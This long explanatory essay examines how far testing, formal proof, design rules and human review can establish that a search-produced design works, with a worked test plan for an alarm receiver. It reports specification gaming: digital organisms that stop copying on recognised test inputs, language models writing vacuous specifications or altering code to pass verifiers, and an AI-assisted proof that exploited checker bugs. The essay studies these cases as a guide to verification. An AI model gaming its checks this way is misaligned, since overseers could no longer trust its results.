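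Stopping early is the simplest precaution, but the right time to stop depends on the errors. With the bug, stopping at 1,000 candidates gives the best average result, 2.6. With only normal errors, stopping there instead of at a million loses a third of the achievable value. The engineer may not be able to tell from the scores alone which case applies, especially before the search reaches the bug. It is safer to save the leading design at several stages and test each saved design on real hardware. If the true value has collapsed, the engineer can go back to an earlier design.

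## What testing can establish about a design nobody devised

An engineer can test a design on only a small sample of the inputs, conditions and individual units involved in its use. That is often enough for a conventional design, because the engineer knows how it works and can infer many untested results from a few tested ones. An automated search produces a design without that knowledge, so the same test results justify less confidence.

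### What ordinary testing borrows from the designer

Suppose a clocked circuit has to work from −20 to 60 °C and from 4.5 to 5.5 volts. It fails if a signal arrives after the clock tick at which it is read. In many chips, delays grow as the temperature rises and as the voltage falls, so the engineer tests the slowest chip available at 60 °C and 4.5 volts. If every signal arrives in time in that test, it should also arrive in time under milder conditions. A second test at the opposite extreme checks for signals that arrive too early.

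An evolved circuit without a clock may have no such worst case. In the invented example below, the circuit works as long as two signals arrive at least 0.5 nanoseconds apart, in either order.

| Temperature (°C) | Signal A arrives (ns) | Signal B arrives (ns) | Gap (ns) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 18 | 24 | 6 | Works |
| 20 | 24 | 26 | 2 | Works |
| 40 | 27 | 27 | 0 | Fails |
| 60 | 30 | 28 | 2 | Works |

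The circuit passes at room temperature and at both temperature extremes but fails between 35 and 45 °C. An engineer would have no reason to test it at 40 °C without knowing that it depends on the gap between two delays, which cross near that temperature.

People also choose which tests to write based on what they know about how designs usually fail. Lehman and colleagues observe that programmers write tests with human coders in mind. In one program-repair project, the score limited processor time to stop runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time. A human programmer would be very unlikely to submit such a repair, so nobody had thought to test for it.

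Engineers also test parts separately and calculate the reliability of the whole. If a device needs three modules and each fails in one use out of 1,000, the device fails in about three out of 1,000. The calculation assumes that the modules affect each other only through their intended connections. In Thompson's tone circuit, cells with no wired path to the output still influenced it, so separate tests of each cell would have missed part of the circuit's behaviour.

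Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, list reasons to trust a conventional product beyond its own test results. Its designers use methods backed by well-understood theory, keep the design simple, change little from earlier products that worked, and build it to withstand more stress than it will meet. They argue that most of this support is weaker for software, which can fail on one particular combination of events without excess stress. The same applies to an evolved circuit that depends on finely balanced delays. Evolution also makes small changes, but the intermediate designs have no service record and have only been scored by the same evaluator.

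Tests are more informative for some search-designed products than for others. The physics of radio waves makes a wire antenna's gain vary smoothly with direction and frequency, whether a person or a search algorithm chose its shape. A few hundred measurements in a test chamber are therefore almost as informative for an evolved antenna as for a conventional one.

### What a run without failures proves

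Where an engineer cannot infer untested results from an understanding of the design, the remaining option is to treat the tests as a random sample. Suppose a design fails with probability p in each use. The probability that n independent trials show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. If n trials produce no failures, the engineer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that

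p is at most about 3/n

Thirty trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 10 percent on the failure probability, at 95 percent confidence. The bound falls to about 1 percent with 300 trials and 0.1 percent with 3,000. These bounds hold only if the trials are representative of real use and sample the population the claim is about. Three thousand trials of one circuit are good evidence about that circuit, but they are a sample of one for estimating how many other copies will work.

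The rule also applies to Thompson's five chips, which could cover only five of the 128 combinations of extremes for seven parameters. If an engineer picks five combinations at random and the circuit passes all of them, up to 45 percent of the combinations could still fail. (This figure comes from the exact formula, since 3/n is too high for such small samples.) An engineer who assumes that any failure depends on at most two parameters needs only six well-chosen combinations to include every possible pair of extremes, one more than the five chips could cover. But that assumption is a claim about how the circuit works, and it would be false for a circuit that fails only when hot, underpowered and built from a slow chip.

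This approach is impractical for safety-critical targets. To show that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, an engineer needs about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average time to the first failure to 114 years.

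Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a clean test. An observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, and sees t₀ hours without failure, should give the system a probability of

t₀/(t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, the system has a 99 percent chance of surviving the next ten hours, but only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Prior knowledge can raise these figures. However, if the target is a median of a million hours to the first failure and the test lasts only 1,000, the observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

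A good record with earlier designs supports some prior belief that a new one will work, but only a limited one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, under a similar assumption of initial ignorance, a method that has succeeded in all of its n projects has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding in the next. The group behind the ST5 antenna built at least five evolved antennas that worked, which would give its next one a probability of 6/7, or 86 percent. This calculation assumes that the next antenna resembles the earlier ones, and a new kind of design may have no similar projects to count.

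Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem either, because the most frequent faults appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in another program's faults to their target and estimated that finding the last necessary fault would alone take 340,000 years.

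Statistical testing is more useful for systems that seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing would be enough even for their target. They add that few real-time systems are like this. But Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who only follow a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce risk. Statistical testing might suit a search-designed circuit that trips an emergency switch, provided the circuit's behaviour doesn't depend on how long it has waited since the last input. Layzell's oscillators, which may have relied on a stored charge, show why the engineer would have to check this.

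### How aviation sets targets it cannot test

Civil aviation nonetheless uses a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Over 30 years, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets this target has roughly a 10 percent chance of ever having a given critical system fail catastrophically. Littlewood and Strigini consider this a reasonable requirement.

Engineers can calculate very low failure rates for physical breakdowns. If a computer breaks down once in 32,000 hours, two independent computers will both break down in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation doesn't work for design faults, because identical computers share them. Having separate teams write different versions helps less than the calculation suggests, since some inputs are hard for everyone. Two runs of a search with the same scoring formula would be even less independent than two teams.

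Aviation therefore excludes software design faults from the numerical target and instead controls how engineers develop the software. Assurance levels run from A, the strictest, for software whose failure would be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. At level A, engineers must trace every line of code to a requirement and exercise all the decision logic in tests. *DO-178C*, the main standard for airborne software, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

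No one can calculate a failure rate from such a process. Its value comes from its long record with designs that people wrote and other people reviewed, and an engineer can't simply assume that record applies to a design produced by a search.

### Why the search's own tests lose their value

The 3/n rule assumes that the design was not chosen using the results of the same trials. Suppose a search produces 10,000 circuits, each of which gives a wrong answer 10 percent of the time, and tests each one in 50 trials. The chance that a circuit passes all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, so around 50 circuits get a perfect score by luck. The rule would put the error rate of each of these circuits below 6 percent. In 50 new trials, each would have a 99.5 percent chance of making at least one mistake.

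If every candidate gets its own new random trials, replacing 3/n with ln(20k)/n keeps the risk of accepting any bad design below 5 percent after testing k designs. The limit is 5.3/n for ten designs, 12.2/n for 10,000, and 16.8/n for a million, so a longer search needs only moderately more testing. This correction does not apply when the search uses the same inputs every time, because it can then produce designs fitted to those particular inputs.

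Charles Ofria ran into this problem while studying how digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves and evolve, withstand harmful mutations. The organisms could copy faster by performing certain tasks, and for this study Ofria wanted to stop their copying rates from improving. After each mutation, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

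The organisms' copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The surviving organisms stopped copying when they received those inputs and copied quickly on others, so the test measured a rate of zero. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator. Selection alone can explain this behavior, since the system deleted every faster mutant that lacked it.

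Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the normal environment. This helped, but the rates continued to improve. Some organisms now performed the useful tasks at random. One that did so half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing its single test and, if it passed, could benefit from the tasks afterwards. Ten tests instead of one would reduce that chance to 0.1 percent, but an organism that performed the tasks only 5 percent of the time would still have a 60 percent chance of passing all ten. More random testing reduces the remaining effect but does not remove it, as expected from the 3/n rule.

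Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. The engineering equivalent is monitoring a product in use.

A regular test schedule can cause the same problem as fixed inputs. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The experiment always alternated the two, and the winning networks ignored nearly all their sensory input and reversed whatever had happened last time. Randomising the order solved the problem. Thompson had avoided it by playing the two tones in random order. If they had alternated, a circuit could have earned a perfect score just by switching its output at each burst.

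A final test needs inputs and conditions that had no influence on the search. Someone who did not write the scoring formula should write the test, working from the intended use, because a person who overlooked a requirement once is likely to overlook it again. The test also loses its independence once its results feed back into the search. If a design fails at 40 °C and the engineer adds performance at 40 °C to the score, a pass at that temperature is no longer independent evidence about the next design.

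### How much verification conventional products need

Even conventional designs take a lot of checking. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people working on chip projects, found that verification takes about half of project time and that most projects are behind schedule. In his announcement of the results, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Harry Foster of Siemens reports that only 5 percent of respondents working on custom chips had a first manufactured version that was good enough for production. The figure was 14.4 percent in 2024, already the lowest in two decades according to Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024).

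The survey does not establish why the rate fell. Many participants work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complicated chips made, and a change in recruitment in 2024 makes comparisons with earlier years harder. Respondents blamed firmware, power, timing, safety and security as well as faulty logic. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) warns that a chip can fail because of interactions across the system even when each block is correct and has passed its checks. Small evolved circuits are much simpler than these chips, but the survey is still a useful warning for anyone who hopes that a search will save most of the development time, because the search replaces only the design work.

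Engineers also use AI to verify designs. According to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of participants use it beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0 percent describe it as broadly integrated. Test generation is among the leading uses. If the same model designs a circuit and writes its tests, the tests may fail to check for something the design left out.

Space hardware must also pass environmental qualification. Typical NASA practice is to shake a unit with twice the highest vibration power expected in flight and to run it in a vacuum at temperatures 10 °C beyond the predicted extremes. These margins are informative for a wire antenna because the stress on its joints rises with the vibration. They would be less informative for the circuit in the earlier example, which would pass at −30 °C and 70 °C but fail at 40 °C.

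Regulators have not settled what to require of designs that come from a search, but their work on machine-learned components addresses a similar problem. *ARP6983 / ED-324*, a 2025 presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, notes that current certification assumes design "done by humans for humans", with code that engineers can trace to requirements. A learned model does not meet that assumption. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add that the usual measure of test coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network, because a single test can activate every neuron.

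The two bodies' draft standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples before installation and do not change afterwards. It excludes the two highest assurance levels, A and B. As of August 2025, the bodies planned to publish it in June 2026 and to include reinforcement learning in a later edition. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early project within these limits, a neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. The network's assurance level is D, and the pilot makes the decision.

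Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, expects developers to test learned models on independent data that reflect real operating conditions. Developers must also analyze which checks to repeat when the hardware changes, which is a sensible rule for evolved circuits too. EASA (2026) has proposed extending its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a person present. Binding rules will take longer. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the first proposed regulations closed in March, and that a second proposal will adapt them to particular areas of aviation.

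In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) proposes that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By that principle, an engineer could use any search program, however poorly understood, as long as the checks on the finished design were sufficient. The difficulty is verifying the design fully, which tests alone can rarely do.

### A test plan for one circuit

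Suppose a company wants to sell an alarm receiver that puts out 5 volts for a 10 kHz tone and 0 volts for a 1 kHz tone. An automated search produced the circuit in a simulator and then fine-tuned it on one prototype board at 20 °C with a 5-volt supply. The receiver must work for ten years, at temperatures from −20 to 60 °C and supply voltages from 4.5 to 5.5 volts, with at most one wrong output in 10,000 bursts of tone. These figures are invented.

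| Test | Class of unintended solution it can catch |
|---|---|
| Second simulator, with a different calculation method and shorter time steps | Evaluator exploit |
| Thirty new boards, with parts from three batches | Physical exploitation of one board's peculiarities |
| Every combination of five temperatures and three supply voltages | Physical exploitation; objective misspecification, since the score covered only one condition |
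| Shielded box, instruments unplugged, different power supply, different start-up order | Physical exploitation of the surroundings |
| Accelerated ageing, followed by the temperature and voltage tests again | Physical exploitation of a property that drifts |
| Silence, both tones together, nearby frequencies, fading tones and a real alarm as the load | Objective misspecification |
| A month in working alarm systems | Objective misspecification, including gaps in the written requirement |

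An unexpected valid solution should pass every test, although the second simulator may reject a sound design. If the simulator predicts failure but all 30 boards work, the boards probably rely on an effect that it omits. That would be physical exploitation, and the engineer would have to find out whether the effect is dependable.

For the temperature and voltage tests, all 30 boards can share one temperature-controlled chamber. The five test temperatures, −20, 0, 20, 40 and 60 °C, would expose the crossing delays in the earlier example. A slow sweep between them could reveal narrower gaps. If each burst lasts a tenth of a second, 2,000 bursts in each of the 15 conditions take 50 minutes, plus the time the chamber needs to change temperature. Each board then receives 30,000 bursts, and if it makes no mistakes, its error rate over this mix of conditions is at most one in 10,000.

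The evidence about future boards is much weaker. If 30 boards all pass, the share of bad ones could still be as high as about 10 percent, so up to 1,000 of the first 10,000 receivers could be faulty. Testing 300 boards without a failure would lower that limit to 1 percent. Giving every board a short test in the factory may be cheaper and would also catch bad soldering.

Even when a circuit is tested inside a shielded box, a measuring cable could supply a connection that the circuit needs. To avoid this, the engineer can run the board from a battery, have its output light a lamp, and read the lamp with a light sensor through a small hole in the box. This test would catch a circuit that depended on an oscilloscope, as Layzell's NOT gate did, or on radio signals from nearby computers.

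Ageing depends most on knowing how the circuit works. Engineers speed it up with heat and usually estimate the effect with the formula

acceleration = exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where T₁ and T₂ are the normal and test temperatures on the absolute scale, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is an energy that depends on the ageing process. Suppose the receiver normally runs at 40 °C and its parts can stand 125 °C. With E = 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for silicon chips, 1,000 hours of testing represent 29 years of use. With E = 0.3 they represent about 15 months, and simulating ten years would take most of a year. Nobody knows which value applies to an effect that nobody has identified. The engineer can age some boards at 85 °C and others at 125 °C, measure how fast the frequency at which the output switches drifts in each group, and estimate E from the difference.

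The company should run the circuit in the second simulator first, because that requires no boards, and leave the month in working alarm systems until last. If the circuit fails a test and the company returns to the search, it should test the next design on new boards, with new random bursts and at some temperatures the search has not used, such as 30 and 50 °C. The required number of bursts also rises with the number of attempts. If the company expects to try up to ten designs, each board should pass 53,000 bursts instead of 30,000.

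## What proof, design rules and human review can establish

Tests with thirty boards and 30,000 bursts of tone still cover only a sample of the possible cases. For some designs, an engineer can check every case, by trying them all or by proof. An engineer can also forbid doubtful designs before the search starts, or ask a person to approve the design the search selects.

### Trying every case

An engineer can check some designs completely, such as Hodjat's multiplexer, the program that looked too short to be correct. A common small multiplexer has two address inputs, which select one of four data inputs, so its six inputs give 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of values.

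Suppose the program is a set of rules, each with conditions and an output of 0 or 1. If the rules may run in any order, each one has to be right on its own, and the program needs eight. Each of the four addresses needs one rule for when the selected input is 1 and another for when it is 0. If the logic engine checks the rules in order and stops at the first match, five are enough. The first four, one for each address, output 1 when the selected input is 1, and the last outputs 0 in every other case.

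An engineer who expects eight rules and finds five has good reason to suspect the scoring code, but running all 64 cases takes a fraction of a second and settles whether the five rules are correct. Hodjat's program passed such a test by relying on the order of evaluation. Lehman and colleagues compare it to Thompson's circuit, because in both cases part of the work happened outside the visible design.

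The result therefore applies to the program and its engine together. If someone moved the five rules to an engine that tried the last one first, the output would always be 0, which is wrong in 32 of the 64 cases.

Each extra input bit doubles the number of cases a full check must cover. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. If the circuit has memory, the engineer also has to check the inputs from every state the circuit can reach.

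### Proving every case

A proof can cover all those cases without running them. The simplest adder is a chain of identical cells. Cell i receives one binary digit from each number, aᵢ and bᵢ, and a carry cᵢ from the cell before it. It produces a sum digit sᵢ and a carry cᵢ₊₁ for the next cell. Trying its eight possible inputs confirms that

aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ = sᵢ + 2cᵢ₊₁

Let A, B and S be the numbers formed by the lowest k digits, and suppose the first k cells add correctly:

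A + B + c₀ = S + 2ᵏcₖ

The next cell adds 2ᵏaₖ and 2ᵏbₖ to both sides. The right-hand side becomes S + 2ᵏ(aₖ + bₖ + cₖ), which equals S + 2ᵏsₖ + 2ᵏ⁺¹cₖ₊₁ by the equation for a single cell, so the first k + 1 cells also add correctly. With no cells, the equation is c₀ = c₀, so a chain of any length is correct.

In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

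An adder from an automated search might have no regular chain to reason about. Engineers can then use equivalence checking, in which a program tries to prove that the new circuit and a trusted one give the same output for every input. If they don't, the program usually finds an input on which they differ. The method suits unfamiliar designs because nobody has to understand the new circuit.

However, these proofs treat gates as perfect switches. A correct proof based on Thompson and Layzell's logic diagram of the tone circuit would have ruled out any response to the length of a pulse, but the real circuit did respond to it.

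### Seventeen million lines

Computers can now check extremely long proofs. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge produced it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program called the kernel checks every step.

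The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. They relied on four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about judging such claims:

- Does the formal statement match the intended theorem?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Is the proof valid?

The last three questions were answered by computer. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools compared the proved theorem with the intended statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. One checker took about 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

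Only the first question required mathematical judgement, and the statement fits on one line: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library that experts vet. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have tailored that statement to the proof.

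Even this line needed a correction. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that Loeffler's first version did not exclude s = 1. The zeta function has no value there, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. The mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been 0, the statement would have been trivially false. The assigned value is about −0.977, so the omission was harmless.

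A proof checker, like any evaluator, can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple arithmetic procedure. It passed both Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated version of a separate checker, nanoda. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the supposed proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program.

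De Moura reports that when an AI system found further mistakes in the kernel, the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Before then, Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) had concluded that independent checking is of little use, because its author knew of no case where a second checker had caught an error that the kernel missed.

The bugs led to con-leche, a proof checker that Claude wrote under close human supervision. Claude also proved that anything con-leche accepts is consistent with set theory. Because the compiler could still contain bugs, the developers made a second version of the checker in another programming language (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner, who supervised the work, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without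 being asked to.

### A machine has no one-line specification

The Riemann hypothesis was easy to certify because mathematicians had agreed on a short statement of it. A machine's specification is long and seldom complete. The ST5 antenna's original requirements left out the region along the axis, and a valid proof that the design met them would not have revealed the gap.

Mathematicians have similar trouble when a statement depends on many definitions. Xena discusses a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 crucial lines of AI-generated definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases. OpenAI released 290 papers with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed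 that it did.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result concerns arbitrary ambiguous text, so an expert can still check a particular short statement. But it is a reason to distrust a fully automatic translation of a 200-page requirements document.

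A proof about hardware also needs assumptions about the physical world. For the alarm receiver, an engineer might assume that every cell responds within 5 nanoseconds and prove from that that the output is always right. If a cell on a hot board takes 6 nanoseconds, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to that board. Only measurements can show whether the assumption holds.

Engineers can combine proof and testing. According to the Lean project's website, Amazon's cloud division did this for Cedar, a language for access rules. It proved security properties of a model written in Lean, then ran the model and the production code on the same inputs and compared the results. Hardware engineers can similarly prove a property of a circuit model and test real boards against that model.

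### Proofs of too little

A proof of a weak property covers every input but may still permit a useless design. GenProg's faulty sorting program returned an empty list, which counts as sorted, so someone could have correctly proved that its output was always in order.

The table shows how much a specification must state for an even simpler task, finding the largest number in the list 5, 3, 7. The property in the first row comes from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026).

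| Property proved | A wrong answer it allows |
|---|---|
| The result is at least 0 | 0 |
| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | 100 |
| The result is one of the numbers in the list | 5 |
| The result is in the list and at least as large as every number in it | None |

The last property still leaves open what should happen when the list is empty.

Language models have become good at satisfying a verifier when someone else supplies the specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models had to write programs and proofs from formal specifications. On one set of tasks, the best model succeeded 76 percent of the time in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and 31 percent in Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single result on an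 easier test, restoring missing hints in Dafny programs, rose from about 68 to 89 percent.

When a language model writes both a program and its specification, a high verification rate can be meaningless. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7 and gave it simple programming tasks. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs for one benchmark. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the clause that states what the result must satisfy, so the verifier had proved only general properties, such as that the program eventually stops. Only 1.9 percent had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. The examples in the prompt contained no postconditions either, so the result is stronger evidence that the 99.1 percent figure is a poor measure of correctness than that the model is poor at writing specifications.

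Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires that reference every time. On two Rust benchmarks, 11.5 and 14.8 percent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. The rest may be correct, but on the harder benchmark only 535 of 6,870 attempts succeeded from start to finish.

Other studies found similar gaps:

- In *Spec-Harness* (2026), 25.7 percent of 14,934 verified specifications lacked a postcondition or came with code that the model had changed. Many of the others accepted wrong outputs.
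- *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) covers more difficult programs in C. Only 31.4 percent of 2,727 generated functions passed the verifier, and about 12 percent of those with loops or with several processes running at once.
- *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a test on real bugs in large Java projects, in which postconditions written by language models caught one in eight.

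Some of the accepted specifications in *Spec-Harness* were vacuous because their preconditions ruled out every valid input. A proof that a brake works for all cars of negative weight would be vacuous in the same way.

It is also safer to fix the specification before the search begins, because an agent that designs a part and then writes its specification could copy a mistake from the design into the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications for programs that contained errors. Among the specifications that wrongly let a faulty program pass, more had copied the program's mistake than were merely too weak. For GPT-5.4-mini, 17 had copied the mistake and 12 were too weak in one setting, compared with 21 and 13 in another.

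In chip design, engineers write assertions, which are properties the circuit should have, and try to prove that they hold. *AssertLLM2* (2026) warns that proven assertions may check only shallow properties. Engineers can test for this by inserting faults and counting how many the assertions detect. In *AssertGen* (2025), generated assertions detected 31 percent of the faults inserted in a common interface circuit, while those from two earlier methods detected under 2 percent. *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026) reports a negative experience with two assertion generators and uses handwritten assertions for its work on processors instead.

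Inserted faults can also guide the writing of assertions. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) describes a method that removes empty and weak properties by rejecting assertions that do not distinguish a faulty circuit from a sound one. The method would not have supplied the ST5 antenna's missing requirement, because a change to a design counts as a fault only if it violates some property.

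### Rules that do the checking in advance

An engineer can also restrict the search to designs that a general argument already covers. For example, if every signal has to wait for a clock, one timing calculation covers every circuit the search can return. Thompson objected to such constraints because they exclude useful physical behavior as well as faults. The table shows both effects for rules that engineers adopted or considered in earlier cases.

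| Rule | Faults it excludes | What else it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Signals wait for a clock | Dependence on exact delays | Thompson's tone circuit |
| Inputs connect only to transistor gates | Logic gates that cannot drive one another | Compact circuits that pass the input signal through a transistor |
| Only step functions with steps of fixed width | Narrow spikes that mislead numerical integration | Functions with finer detail |
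| Only points with whole-number coordinates | Solutions that depend on rounding | Better arrangements at other positions |
| No auxiliary coils in the tokamak | Mechanical strain from those coils | Gentle use of the same coils |

Counting the layouts a rule excludes exaggerates how much the rule limits a design. Sengupta's 16 by 16 grid allows 2²⁵⁶ layouts. If a factory can make metal only in blocks of two by two squares, the grid shrinks to 8 by 8 and the number of layouts to 2⁶⁴. The rule removes all but one in about 6 × 10⁵⁷, but many of the excluded layouts differ from a permitted one by only a few of the original squares and would behave almost the same.

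The recorded cases suggest that a well-chosen rule can restrict a search with little loss in the results. The tokamak controller held the plasma without the auxiliary coils, and the second ST5 antenna met its requirements without branches. Stoica and colleagues' rule about transistor gates made their search nearly ten times faster, and the same project produced a new six-transistor circuit. But a clocking rule would have ruled out Thompson's tone circuit entirely, since he had supplied no clock.

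This evidence is indirect. Measuring the loss would require running the same search with and without a rule, then comparing the best designs that passed the same independent tests. The teams reported that their restricted searches succeeded, which leaves open how much better an unrestricted search could have done.

Sankaralingam (2026), in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, proposes a strict version of this approach for processors. Language models would combine components that engineers have already verified, and new functions would appear only at the interfaces between them. Each generation of chips would introduce one new feature. Sankaralingam does not quantify how much these limits would reduce novelty.

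Limiting the new work to interfaces also leaves a lot to check. Twenty components can form 190 pairs, and Siemens EDA warned in its survey that chips can fail through interactions between blocks that are each correct. Pre-verified blocks reduce the work only if their proofs cover the conditions created by the blocks they are newly connected to.

### How much autonomy

Sankaralingam, a researcher at Nvidia, wants automated systems to do most of the design work. In a typical week, they would generate 10,000 candidate architectures and narrow them in stages to one or two. Sankaralingam's paper reports that in 471 of 475 runs, language models produced a mechanism that another language model judged workable, but nobody built the hardware.

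The paper accepts that a search may exploit a bad objective or an inaccurate simulator. Its main safeguards are several objectives, varied workloads, data from chips in use, and human oversight of the decision to manufacture. It argues that gaming one objective usually makes others worse.

Scoring a design on several objectives helps if they rely on separate calculations and at least one covers what the others leave out. It did not help with Feldt's aircraft brake, because a single overflow brought every stress in the score to zero.

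The case for varied workloads is stronger. Ellefsen's networks exploited the fixed alternation of food and poison, and randomizing the order prevented this. But variety helps only with conditions that somebody thinks to vary. Layzell would have had to test with the soldering iron unplugged to discover that his circuit depended on it.

Ofria solved his problem with data from use, after the original test and one improved version had failed. A bad organism did no damage in that computer experiment, but the first real trials on the tokamak put the machine under heavy strain. Sankaralingam acknowledges that a first generation has no data from use, and proposes compensating with modest targets and thorough prototyping.

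### Requiring an explanation

A stricter position is that nobody should use a design until someone can explain how it works. An explanation can reveal what happens in cases that tests cannot reach. Only an analysis of how AlphaEvolve's sets of 30,000 numbers were constructed showed that their advantage would vanish in much larger sets. Krenn's team found a principle that let them judge further experiments by hand.

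The rule would also have blocked good designs. Engineers can fully measure Sengupta's passive chip layouts, even though people cannot really understand them. Hodjat's team knew the multiplexer program was correct before they knew why.

The explanation behind an approval can also be wrong. A reviewer who approved the tone circuit in 1997 would have relied on Thompson's idea of interfering copies, but later measurements showed that the circuit did not time a pulse that way.

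Sankaralingam expects machine-generated designs to come with explanations that engineers can audit. Wang and Liu's software architects gave reasons for their designs, but one was an unsupported assumption about faster hardware. A reader could at least find the assumption because it was written down, so the explanation was useful as a list of things to check, though not as evidence that the design would work.

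### What reviewers caught and missed

Dharna and colleagues call for human scientific judgement alongside clear objectives and rigorous verification. The recorded cases show how experts first reacted to unusual results.

| Case | First human reaction | What it turned out to be |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic layouts | No expert could accept them | Unusable |
| Aircraft brake | Suspiciously good | An overflow |
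| Multiplexer | Too short to be correct | Correct in every case |
| Walking with no foot contact | Impossible | A working gait in simulation |
| Krenn's quantum experiments | Impossible | Confirmed |
| AlphaGo's Move 37, in a 2016 match of the board game Go | Perhaps an operator's mistake | A brilliant move in a game it won |
| GenProg's 55 reported repairs | Accepted | Correct for two bugs |

In the first six cases, the experts noticed something strange but could not tell from that alone whether the design was good or bad. They were right to investigate, but rejecting these designs would often have been a mistake. Readers cannot calculate a success rate from the table, because people collected most of these stories for being surprising.

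GenProg's repairs are more worrying because they looked ordinary enough to publish. Other researchers found the errors by rerunning the tests and reading each patch. Reading the patches worked because they were short and the researchers knew the intended behaviour.

Long familiarity with a system does not guarantee that people have found its flaws either. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary algorithm that played the 1980s video game *Q\*bert* and found a way of finishing the first level that made the platforms blink and points accumulate, raising the record from about 24,000 to nearly a million. People had played the game for decades, but its original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

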